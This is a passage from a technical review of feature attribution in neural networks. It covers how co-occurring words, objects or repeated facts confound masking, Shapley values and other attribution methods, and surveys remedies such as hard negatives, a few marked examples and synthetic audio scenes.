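If the training data never contained "ocean" without "surfer", it did not determine how the network should respond to "ocean" alone. The response may depend partly on the network's random starting values. Hase and colleagues raise a similar objection to unfamiliar inputs. Another network trained on the same data might respond differently, so the test's result applies only to the network tested. Segments cut from a recording may also contain parts of neighbouring words. Natural sentences with only one of the words, such as "a boat crosses the ocean", would avoid the cuts and the long silences, but someone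 would have to find or record them.

A network can also represent two things separately even if its training labels don't specify which one is the named object. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, studied objects that usually appear with the same background, such as trains with tracks and snowmobiles with snow. They collected the regions that a trained network had identified as each object and grouped them by the similarity of the network's internal features. For "racket", the groups corresponded to the player, the court and the racket. In 182 of 1,000 classes, at least one group showed something other than the object.

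A person then marked which groups showed the object, and the program ignored the others. This raised the share of snowmobiles located correctly from 32% to 60% without retraining. The network already represented snowmobiles and snow separately, but it had no information about which one the label "snowmobile" referred to. This method may work less well for two things that always appear together. The network had learned 1,000 classes, and snow probably appeared in many pictures without a snowmobile, which would have made it useful to represent snow separately.

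### Correlated scenes in CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP model measures how well a caption fits a picture. Its training data pair whole pictures with whole captions, without indicating which words describe which parts of the picture, so it has much the same problem as the keyword networks.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, developed a method that scores pairs of words and image regions. CLIP turns the picture $a$ and the caption $b$ into two vectors and takes their dot product, $g(a) \cdot h(b)$. The method extends integrated gradients to two inputs. It compares the picture with a black image $r_a$ and the caption with an empty text $r_b$, and gives feature $i$ of the picture and feature $j$ of the caption the joint score

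$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \left(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj}\right) (b - r_b)_j.$$

Here $J^a$ and $J^b$ contain the gradients of the two vectors, averaged along the path from the empty input to the real one. The attribution for a word and an image region is the sum of the scores for all their features. All the scores add up to approximately the similarity that CLIP calculates.

Moeller and colleagues used this to check whether a model linked an object's name to the right part of the picture. They measured the share of the name's positive attribution that fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. In one version of CLIP, this share averaged 0.92 for sheep but only 0.07 for snowboards.

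They then collected the cases in which the share was below 0.2, about 200 for each of three versions of CLIP, and sorted them by hand. For each version, about half the cases came from what they call visually correlated scenes, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices, where the same objects usually appear together. They suggest that CLIP has difficulty telling such objects apart, perhaps because its training provides too little information to do so. If bats nearly always appear on baseball fields, CLIP can match a caption to its picture as well by connecting "bat" with the field as by connecting it with the bat.

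The one-half figure is hard to interpret because Moeller and colleagues don't report how common these scenes were among the successes. If half of all the pictures showed such scenes, we would expect half of the failures to show them too. Object size may also affect the results. A snowboard fills much less of a typical picture than a flock of sheep does, so less of the attribution would fall inside its box by chance.

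CLIP usually tells objects apart. In pictures with two different objects, the attribution between an object's name and that object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the attribution between the name and the other object was negative in 65.6%. The exceptions were often in scenes whose objects tend to appear together, such as kitchens and tennis courts.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested CLIP more directly by changing which objects appear together. They used a version trained on 400 million public pictures with captions, so they could count how often any two words occurred in the same caption. To correct for how common each word is, they used pointwise mutual information:

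$$\text{PMI}(w, w') = \log \frac{p(w, w')}{p(w)\,p(w')}.$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 captions, 40 contain "ocean", 60 contain "surfer" and 30 contain both. If the words were independent, 2.4 captions would contain both on average. The actual count is 12.5 times that, and the natural logarithm of this ratio, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is about 2.5. PMI is zero for independent words and negative for words that appear together less often than they would by chance.

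Qu and Xie used an image generator to make pictures of 200,000 pairs of things and asked CLIP to identify one thing in each pair. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between accuracy and PMI was 0.97. A much larger version of CLIP reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. The image generator may also draw unusual pairs less well, which could explain part of the gap, although Qu and Xie found its pictures of rare pairs realistic.

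Their next experiment largely avoids this problem. They pasted a small picture of another object at a random position on an ordinary photograph, covering at most a tenth of it, so the main object always came from a real photograph. Accuracy was still 10 points lower for the pairs with the lowest PMI than for those with the highest, so CLIP's answer about one object depended on which other object was present.

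The effect also appeared in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures using CLIP's image features. When a question mentioned things that often occur together, LLaVA tended to answer "yes" whether or not that was correct.

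## Redundant evidence within one input

If a network can use either "ocean" or "surfer" as evidence for "ocean", the two words are redundant evidence when a recording contains both. Each is enough to support the prediction, so hiding one barely changes the output. The same can happen when a speaker repeats a word, or when a report gives a figure in both a chart and the text.

### Either word or both words

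Suppose two models receive an input containing the words A and B. Each gives a probability of 0.95 when both words are present and 0.03 when neither is. When only one word is present, whichever it is, one model (the either-word model) gives 0.93 and the other (the both-words model) gives only 0.05.

| Score for each word | Either-word model | Both-words model |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-out (drop from 0.95) | 0.02 | 0.90 |
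| Masked-in | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Shapley value averages what a word adds when it comes first and when it comes second. In the either-word model, a word adds 0.90 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second. In the both-words model, it adds 0.02 if it comes first and 0.90 if it comes second. The averages are the same:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.90 + 0.02) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.02 + 0.90) = 0.46.$$

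Shapley values therefore don't distinguish a model that needs only one of the two words from a model that needs both. Using masked-in and masked-out scores together does, because masked-in scores test whether a word is sufficient and masked-out scores test whether it is necessary. With masked-out scores alone, neither word appears to matter to the model that needs only one, and with masked-in scores alone, neither appears to matter to the model that needs both.

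Each word would also have a Shapley value of 0.46 in many other models. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's output on the full input and on the empty one, which is 0.92 here, and they are equal for two words that the model treats alike. For example, if the output were 0.49 with either word alone, the effects of the words would add up, and the Shapley values would still be 0.46. A linear model fitted to all four combinations of words, which is a simple version of ContextCite, also gives each word 0.46 in all three cases.

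*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) explains what the Shapley value mixes together. With two attributes, each one's value is its unique contribution plus half of their redundancy and half of their synergy, which is the effect that appears only when both are present. In the example, each word's unique contribution is 0.02. The other 0.44 is half of a shared 0.88, which is redundancy in the either-word model and synergy in the both-words model. One can tell which of the two is larger by subtracting the outputs for each word alone from the outputs for both and neither:

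$$v(\{A,B\}) + v(\varnothing) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}).$$

The result is −0.88 for the either-word model and +0.88 for the both-words model. It is zero when the effects are additive, but also when redundancy and synergy cancel. *InstaSHAP* (2025) makes the same distinction for correlated inputs, and gives examples in which Shapley values divide both kinds of shared effect among the features.

The same problem arises when the players are whole models instead of words. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) describes two models that always give identical responses. Either one alone provides the full value of 1, so removing one leaves the value unchanged, but each gets a Shapley value of 1/2.

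*MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which one feature influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly influences the outcome. Once the third is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. Suppose the first feature has variance 1, each later step adds noise with variance 1, and importance means variance explained. The Shapley values are then 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. The positive values for the first two features could lead someone to measure them, even though dropping them would not reduce accuracy.

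Shapley values have an advantage when there are more than two words. Suppose a model outputs 0.95 for a three-word input, 0.93 for any two of the words, 0.05 for any one, and 0.03 for the empty input. Each word then has a masked-out score of 0.02 and a masked-in score of 0.05, so with both kinds of masking, no word seems to matter. The Shapley value of each word is 0.31, which correctly shows that the words matter, but not how. Finding that out requires hiding or keeping two words at a time.

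Redundancy may partly explain why masked-out did so much worse than masked-in in the keyword experiments. If a network can use either "surfer" or "ocean" as evidence for a keyword, hiding one of them changes its output little, and small accidental differences decide which segment ranks highest. But the gap was larger with word-list labels than with image-derived ones, even though related words should matter less with word-list labels. Redundancy within a single word is a more likely cause there, because many of the fixed windows hid only part of a word, and the rest may have been enough for the network. Olaleye and colleagues did not test either explanation.

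### Complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result that applies to any attribution method that is both complete and linear, such as Shapley values.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output for a baseline $\mu$:

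$$\sum_j \phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

The baseline can be a single input, such as a black image, or a collection of inputs, such as the training data. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives feature $j$ the same score as it would for $f_j$ alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear.

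The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model responds to changes in one feature near its current value. For instance, they may want to know whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased. Let $r$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models whose output rises in a particular way, and $s$ the lowest probability over all models whose output falls in a particular way. For every method of deciding from the scores alone,

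$$r + s \le 1.$$

A coin toss gives $r = s = 0.5$, which already reaches this limit. A rule that is right at least 80% of the time for every such rising model must be right at most about 20% of the time for some falling models.

For example, suppose a model's only feature is loudness, which is 0.8 in a recording and 0 in the baseline, and the model's outputs for these values are 0.6 and 0.1. Completeness fixes the score at 0.5, the difference between the two outputs. But the output could still be rising, falling or flat around a loudness of 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour near the input, there is a fairly simple model that has both. They use linearity to extend the argument to models with many features.

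The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores are uninformative for a typical trained network. It requires a rich enough set of possible models, which neural networks of reasonable size provide. For linear models, most attribution methods give the right answer. The feature must also be able to take more than a few values, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes in question. A word that is either present or absent doesn't meet these conditions, so the theorem doesn't cover the two-word example, although the example has the same pattern of equal scores and different behaviour.

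Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst case matters in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets of tables or images. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, LIME and smoothed gradients sometimes did better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people normally use these methods to highlight whole regions.

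Their remedy is to test the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs. Masking is a test of this kind. Masked-out scores aren't complete, since they add up to 0.04 for the either-word model and 1.80 for the both-words model, instead of 0.92. But each score correctly measures what happens when one word is removed and everything else stays.

### Rankings that change with retraining

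Redundancy also affects people who train the same kind of model more than once. One training run may produce a network that relies mainly on "ocean", and another a network that relies mainly on "surfer". Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can then have all of three desirable properties:

- It is faithful if it ranks one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature more importance.
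- It is stable if it is the same for every training run.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with complete scores in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.)

The theorem applies when features are collinear, meaning they tend to rise and fall together, and different training runs rank them in opposite orders. To see why it holds, suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must put one of the two words first, say "ocean", and because it is stable, it must do so for every network. But at least one network gives more importance to "surfer", and a ranking faithful to that network must put "surfer" first, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts "surfer" first.

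A heatmap that highlights "surfer" is still correct for a network that relies more on "surfer", even if another training run would produce a different network. But it doesn't show that "surfer" is generally the more important word for the task. Low agreement between seeds in speech models may likewise reflect real differences between the models.

Since the proof assumes that the networks disagree, the practical question is how often they do. Correlation by itself is not enough. Suppose the difference in importance between two features varies over training runs like a normal distribution with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of runs that reverse the average order is then

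$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is 50% if the features are equally important on average, 31% if the difference is half a standard deviation, and 2% if it is two standard deviations.

Caraker and colleagues found examples of both extremes. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in the importance ranking about half the time. In a set of loan records, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as important.

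#### A test on text

They also tested text from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. They trained 50 models, each made of many small decision trees, with up to 1,000 words as features. The most important word was unstable in 60% of the documents, and the top three were unstable in 91%. But only two pairs of words flipped order in more than 10% of comparisons. The least stable pair, "eternal" and "hell", flipped in 18.6%.

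These results are compatible because 50 models provide many chances for a disagreement. If each model had an independent 2% chance of having an unusual top word for a document, at least one of the 50 would do so in 64% of documents. Several words in a document can also have nearly equal top scores, so the top word may change between models even if any given pair of words rarely swaps order. And a word's average importance over a collection usually varies less between models than its score in a single document.

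The test shows that the top word in an explanation can depend on the training run. It is weaker evidence that redundancy causes this, because most of the words were only weakly correlated. Even "eternal" and "hell" had a correlation of 0.37.

In a smaller test, Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, five times to judge film reviews. They ranked the words in test sentences by the attention each received. The order of neighbouring words was unstable in 14.5% of pairs, whether training lasted for one pass through the data or three. One unstable pair was "not" and "bad", with a flip rate of 40%. A reader needs both words to understand "not bad", so they are not redundant. Their order may instead be unstable because neither word clearly matters more when both are necessary.

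#### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. One trains $M$ models, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie if the difference between two features is too small to trust:

$$\bar{\phi}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_j(f_i), \qquad Z = \frac{|\bar{\phi}_j - \bar{\phi}_k|}{\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{M}}.$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two features over the models. A $Z$ below 1.96 counts as a tie. If 25 models give an average difference of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.10, $Z$ is 0.5 and the features are tied. With an average difference of 0.06 and the same standard deviation, $Z$ is 3 and the order is reliable.

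In a test on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9 between features, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which rankings flipped from 18.7% to 3.7%. Small differences require many more models. Getting the order wrong no more than 5% of the time takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. That is about 120 models if $\Delta = 0.15\,\sigma$. Training that many models is practical for small decision trees but not for a large language model.

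Averaged scores may also be of little help to someone investigating one deployed model, because they describe what models trained in this way tend to use. Caraker and colleagues suggest giving that person the deployed model's scores, with a warning that the scores may change after retraining.

If half of 26 networks rely only on "ocean" and the other half only on "surfer", the two words' average scores are equal, just as they are if every network relies on both words equally. The spread of scores across the networks would distinguish these cases. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the networks share. If image-derived labels favour "surfer", nearly every training run may learn to rely on it, and the average will be stable but point to the wrong word for "ocean".

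### Facts that appear more than once

Language models often answer questions about documents that state the same fact more than once. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common this is in two sets of questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The dataset marks a chart on page 7 as the evidence for the answer, 92%. The same percentage appears in the text on page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

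In one dataset, 19.5% of the questions had an exact copy of a necessary fact outside the marked evidence, and in the other, 28% did. A language model labelled the questions, and two people independently checked 60 of them. They found copies in four of the 30 questions labelled as having none, so the true shares may be closer to a third.

A test that accepts only the marked evidence is too strict when the input contains copies of that evidence. Yuan and colleagues compared four search programs on 46 questions whose evidence also appeared on another page. Counting only the marked page as correct lowered the share of questions with a correct top result by 13 to 24 percentage points.

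They then tested masking on four models. Each model received six pages, including the marked evidence and any copy of it. The table gives the share of questions each model still answered correctly after masking, out of those it answered correctly when nothing was hidden.

| Model | Questions with a copy | Marked evidence hidden | All known copies hidden too | No copy, marked evidence hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
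| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked evidence was hidden but became wrong when every known copy was hidden. Masked-out scoring would have made the marked evidence look unimportant in these cases, although the answer depended on the fact it contained. Hiding an equal area of random text changed far fewer answers, so the loss of context does not explain the result. The samples are small. Some answers stayed correct even with every known copy hidden because the information was still visible elsewhere, for example in a picture, which would make the measured effect of the copies too small.

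ContextCite scored evidence lower when the input also contained a copy of it. Yuan and colleagues ran the method on the text-only model with 128 random maskings per question. The marked passage's average rank was 2.7 without a copy and 13.0 with one, and its score fell to about a third. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as the score of a single passage with no copy.

Random masking dilutes the credit given to repeated evidence. If a fact appears three times and any one copy is enough, a copy matters only when the other two are hidden. With each copy hidden half the time, this happens in a quarter of the maskings, so an ordinary linear fit gives each copy a quarter of the fact's full effect. Shapley values would give each a third. Either way, a search for the single most important passage may rank an unimportant passage that appears only once above all three.

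One remedy is to find the copies and hide them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model state the fact in the marked evidence, searched the document for similar passages, and asked the model to check whether each one stated the same fact. Hiding the passages it accepted closed 78% of the gap in the share of correct answers between hiding only the marked evidence and hiding every known copy. A simpler rule, hiding every passage that contained the same number or phrase, lowered that share further, but it hid three times as much of the document, including passages where the number meant something else.

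Even knowing every copy of the evidence isn't enough to tell which one the model used. Suppose one model normally uses the chart and uses the text only if the chart is missing, while another does the opposite. Both models answer correctly if either source is visible and fail if neither is, so masking gives the same results for both.

### The right evidence and the evidence used

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, studied language models that choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. Their method of the same name predicts masked-out scores from the model's attention weights, much as AT2 does. But it is meant to find evidence for the right answer, which can differ from the evidence the model used.

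They compared Jevidence with the masked-out scores themselves on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the evidence. They mainly measured how often the top-ranked passage matched the marked evidence. They also sorted the questions by what happened when the marked evidence was removed. The table shows Jevidence's lead in percentage points for two models, one of which had extra training for this kind of decision.

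| Effect of removing marked evidence | Lead, specially trained model | Lead, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one marked passage lowers the answer's probability by at least 0.05 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| No single marked passage has this effect | 20 to 30 | 34 to 42 |

Masked-out scoring works well when masking a single passage changes the model's output, and fails otherwise. The second row combines questions where several marked passages were redundant, questions where the evidence also appeared in unmarked passages, and questions the model could answer without the document.

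Jevidence did better than the masking scores it was trained to predict, probably because it learned, from questions where removing a passage had a clear effect, which attention heads point to useful evidence. These heads can attend to both copies of a repeated fact, even if removing just one changes nothing. A method trained to predict masking results can therefore find marked evidence that masking itself misses.

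Better agreement with the marked evidence doesn't make Jevidence a more faithful attribution method. If a model can answer without the document, every passage should get a low score when it is masked out, and an attribution that highlights the marked passage may misrepresent what the model did. Jevidence also often found the marked passage when the model's answer was wrong. For one small model, its top-ranked passage matched the marked evidence in 90.2% of the questions the model got right and 77.6% of those it got wrong.

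Cheng and colleagues also took 550 questions about financial reports and asked models whether a proposed answer was correct. Replacing the correct number with a wrong one, or with the letter "x", barely affected Jevidence but made masked-out scores much worse at finding the marked evidence. Jevidence's stability helps a reader who wants to check the answer, but is less clearly useful for understanding the model, which may have used different evidence when the question changed.

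### Answers the model already knew

A language model can memorize a fact that also appears in its input, and masking the input does not remove the memorized copy. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this with models that answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. They chose a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the new value, and that it had answered from memory if it gave the original one.

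Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The four larger models gave a citation for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for answers from the passages, so a citation doesn't show that the model used the cited passage.

The share of answers that come from memory depends on how much the value changes. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the year moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200. A model may use a passage with a believable year but answer from memory when the year is absurd, so the test partly measures how readily the model uses a false statement.

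Abbas and colleagues then tested whether attribution methods could tell the two kinds of answers apart on the original passages. Scores from masking out whole passages reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67 across models. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.51, practically chance. Whichever source the model used, removing a passage has little effect if other passages or the model's memory can supply the same value.

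The best methods, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, had an average AUROC of about 0.79. But this comparison mostly measures whether the model already knew the answer. Knowing the answer made the model more likely to rely on memory, though it still followed the passages most of the time. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages in 220 cases, and it answered from memory in 13.2% of them after the passages changed. In the other 205 cases, it did so 2.9% of the time.

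Changing a value makes the two sources disagree, which gives information that deletion can't. The same approach could help with duplicated facts. If a chart gives 92% and the text gives 82%, the model's answer shows which one it followed. But a conflict can also change how a model behaves. In about a quarter of the cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the value from the passages and the one it had learned in training, and added that the source seemed wrong. The original passages contained no such conflict, so these answers don't show which source the model had used before the change.

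## Information that separates co-occurring words

If "ocean" and "surfer" always occur together, weak labels can't show which sound the label "ocean" belongs to. Some kinds of additional information resolve this and let a network learn where the word is, while others only show what a trained network uses. Getting this information requires anything from a few extra labels to more than a million runs of a model.

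### Recordings with only one of the words

In the invented example with image-derived labels, 57 of the 60 utterances with "surfer" had the label "ocean" (0.95), compared with 36 of the 40 utterances with "ocean" (0.90). Suppose someone adds 20 utterances that contain "surfer" but not "ocean" and don't have the label. The share for "surfer" falls to

$$\frac{57}{60+20} = 0.71,$$

while the share for "ocean" remains 0.90, so "ocean" now has the higher score. Four such utterances would already put it ahead, since 57/64 is 0.89, but so small a lead could be an accident of the sample. Adding utterances that contain only "ocean" works much less well. Even if all of them had the label, it would take 41 to raise the share for "ocean" above 0.95.

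Choe and colleagues suggest the same remedy for photographs. Adding pictures of water without ducks lowers the probability that a picture with water shows a duck, but doesn't change the probability that a picture with a duck's feet shows one. One of their datasets contains only birds, and they believe that adding pictures without birds would improve its results.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such pictures hard negatives. A picture of rails without a train is negative because it shows no train, and hard because a model that recognises trains by their rails will get it wrong. Ordinary collections contain few hard negatives, so models learn to rely on rails. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2022) added hard negatives to a classifier's training data and used the classifier to mark objects pixel by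 pixel. This did better than earlier methods on a standard collection, and the only extra work was labelling some more whole pictures.

More data of the usual kind doesn't have this effect. *The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation* (2019) describes a model that labelled more than 45% of background pixels as "train". A method trained on additional pictures of every class had similar trouble with trains and boats. The paper proposes counting how often each kind of scene occurs with each object, picking scenes that often occur with one object but rarely with any other, and collecting pictures of those scenes without the object.

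Co-occurring spoken keywords are harder to separate when the labels come from images. If a speaker describes a surfer at sea without saying "ocean", the recording doesn't help, because the image classifier still detects the sea in the photograph. Separating the two words requires photographs of surfers somewhere else, such as in a car park, and people to describe them aloud. With word-list labels, any caption that mentions a surfer but not the ocean is enough.

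Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, found a way to manage with very few new labels. Their network has two outputs, $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$, and training makes both of them fit the labelled examples. On a separate set of unlabelled examples, it also makes their answers as independent of each other as possible, by minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2)\,\big\|\,p(\hat{y}_1)\,p(\hat{y}_2)\big),$$

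which is zero if knowing one answer says nothing about the other. Simply making the outputs disagree would not be enough, because one could reverse the other's answers while using the same feature. A person then labels the examples on which the outputs differ most, and the output that gets more of them right is the one to keep. If all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass and all the camels on sand, for example, one output may learn the animals and the other the backgrounds. The label of a single cow in a desert then identifies the right one.

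In tests where the right feature and the misleading one were completely correlated in the training data, this method did better with four new labels than two ordinary retraining methods did with 128. Each training step takes about twice as long, and the unlabelled examples must include some where one feature appears without the other. With spoken captions, the two outputs might also not depend on "ocean" and "surfer", because "wave" and "surfboard" fit the labels nearly as well.

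Lee, Yao and Finn mention that one could also choose between the outputs by looking at their Grad-CAM heatmaps, which needs no new labels. This would be risky for keywords, since Grad-CAM was close to chance at locating them.

None of this works for words that never occur apart in real use. Almost no recordings, for example, contain "Hong" without "Kong". Retraining on new recordings also produces a new network, so it does not show which evidence the old one used. To find that out, one can run the old network on the new recordings without training on them.

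### A few marked locations

Marking where a word occurs can separate it from another word even if the two always occur together. If a listener marks "ocean" near the end of a recording, "surfer" at the beginning can't be the word the label refers to. The listener has to know the language, though, and marking ten examples of each of the 67 keywords would mean finding the start and end of 670 words.

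Choe and colleagues tested how much a few marked examples help. They trained a simple network directly on the small set of marked pictures that they had otherwise used only to choose settings for the weakly supervised methods. The table gives average scores over three types of network, where higher is better. The last column is for a baseline that always guesses the centre of the picture.

| Dataset | Marked pictures per class | Best weakly supervised method | Training on marked pictures | Centre of the picture |
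|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 62.6 | 65.6 | 48.9 |
| Birds | about 5 | 70.8 | 85.0 | 55.9 |
| OpenImages | 25 | 60.5 | 66.4 | 46.7 |
| Average | | 64.5 | 72.3 | 50.5 |

The weakly supervised methods also had far more pictures with ordinary labels, including 1.2 million for ImageNet. In a further test with one type of network, one marked picture per class was enough to beat class activation mapping on birds and OpenImages, and three were enough on ImageNet. The lead on birds is large partly because the dataset's 200 classes are all bird species, so one picture per class provides 200 examples of much the same shape.

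These results are weaker evidence about co-occurring objects than they seem, because the network trained on marked pictures produces one map of "the object", whatever its class. It can do well by finding the most prominent thing in the picture, whereas a keyword network may have to find "ocean" for one query and "surfer" for another in the same recording. The experiment shows that a few marks help a lot, but not how many are needed to separate two particular words.

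Kolesnikov and Lampert's method took much less work per class, because the annotator marked groups of similar image regions as object or distractor instead of drawing boxes. Annotating all 1,000 classes took less than six hours. In the 182 classes with a distractor, the share of objects located correctly rose by 4.9 percentage points on average, and for speedboats it rose from 42% to 80%. Annotating only the 15% of classes whose regions split most clearly into groups would have given half of the total improvement.

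Scores fell for a few classes. A box around a whole person often overlaps a bath towel enough to count as correct for the towel, so removing the person from the heatmap can lower the score.

The same idea might work for speech. A listener could hear a few clips from each group of similar sounds and pick the group that contains "ocean", without marking when the word occurs. The method would fail if the network's internal features did not distinguish the two words.

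Marked locations are also less useful for words that occur side by side, such as "swimming" and "pool". The encoder's vector for a moment in "pool" can include information from the end of "swimming", so a network may point to the right place while still using "swimming". More generally, training on marked locations doesn't guarantee that a network's detections depend on the marked word. It can learn to locate "ocean" with one output while another still detects "ocean" from "surfer".

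### Scenes with known sounds

Someone who builds a recording from separate sounds knows which sounds it contains and when each occurs. *TRACE* used such recordings to test five audio-language models, which answer written questions about sound. Each test recording lasts ten seconds and has up to three short sounds over steady noise. The sounds come from a library of isolated recordings, which the researchers sorted into 74 classes.

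To choose which sound classes to combine, they counted how often the classes occurred together in about 17,000 YouTube videos whose sounds people had marked. For each scene, they picked one class and drew the others in proportion to these counts, so that the scenes contain sounds that tend to occur together in real life.

Each of the 1,000 scenes has four yes-or-no questions. One is about a sound in the scene. Another is about an absent sound that often occurs with the ones present, to test whether a model infers a sound from those that usually accompany it. The other two are about the order of the sounds and how many times one of them occurs. The researchers also made 3,000 altered scenes with one question each.

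They divided each scene into 20 windows of half a second and estimated each window's Shapley value for the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Let $e_t$ be the amount of attribution in window $t$, $T$ the number of windows, and $G$ the set of windows containing the sound or sounds that the question is about. The density ratio compares the average attribution in those windows with the average over the whole scene:

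$$D = \frac{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t \in G} e_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t}.$$

If a sound fills four of the 20 windows and receives 30% of the attribution, the ratio is 30% / 20% = 1.5. An answer counts as grounded if the ratio is above 1. The table shows the results as percentages and includes accuracy only for the unaltered scenes.

| Model | Presence | Order | Counting | All questions | Grounded, all answers | Grounded, wrong answers |
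|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 73.5 | 31.2 | 42.0 | 55.0 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 69.8 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 63.0 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 74.5 | 63.5 | 58.5 | 67.8 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.3 | 70.9 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 73.6 | 73.3 | 92.9 | 78.4 | 72.4 | 72.5 |

The right answer to 68% of the order and counting questions is "no", so the 50% expected from random guessing is too low a baseline for them. A model that always said "no" would do about as well as Kimi-Audio, and only Qwen3-Omni does clearly better than that.

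About two thirds or more of each model's wrong answers were grounded. The researchers conclude that the models usually find the right sound and then misinterpret it. But the share is almost the same among all answers, so this measure hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Attribution spread at random would also have a ratio above 1 in up to about half of cases. Better evidence that the models respond to the right sounds is that these sounds received, on average, 9 to 15 percentage points more of the attribution than their length alone would predict.

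The direction of the attribution is more informative. In 24% to 39% of questions, depending on the model, the attribution was concentrated on the right sound but supported the wrong answer. The direction still can't show what information a model extracted from the sound. A model needs both sounds to determine whether a dog barked before a door slammed, and hiding the bark may change its output whether or not it had detected the order.

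The models were right about 81% of the absent sounds and about 64% of the present ones, although the absent sounds were meant to draw false "yes" answers. The models that did best on absent sounds tended to answer "no" more often overall. *TRACE* has no questions about absent sounds that would be surprising in the scene, so it can't show how much co-occurrence misled the models. Measuring that would require comparing common and rare pairs, as Qu and Xie did for CLIP.

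The altered scenes test whether the models' answers change with the evidence. Some alterations, such as a different background or volume, left the right answer unchanged, but the models still changed 9% to 20% of their answers. When an alteration reversed the right answer, for example by removing a sound, the models changed theirs in only 23% to 46% of cases. In every model, when sounds overlapped in time, the other sounds together received more attribution than the sound in question. This may be partly because a scene can contain two other sounds.

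The attributions took about 200 model runs per question, or about 1.4 million runs per model for all 7,000 questions. Those 200 runs covered fewer than five complete orderings of the 20 windows, so the researchers draw conclusions only from averages over many questions.

Editing or speech synthesis could likewise produce sentences that contain "ocean" without "surfer", or the reverse, to test which word a keyword network uses. But speech is harder to edit than separate sounds, and an unnatural join may itself change the network's output. Replacing "ocean" with the same word from another recording of the speaker tests for this. If the output changes, the editing is part of the effect.

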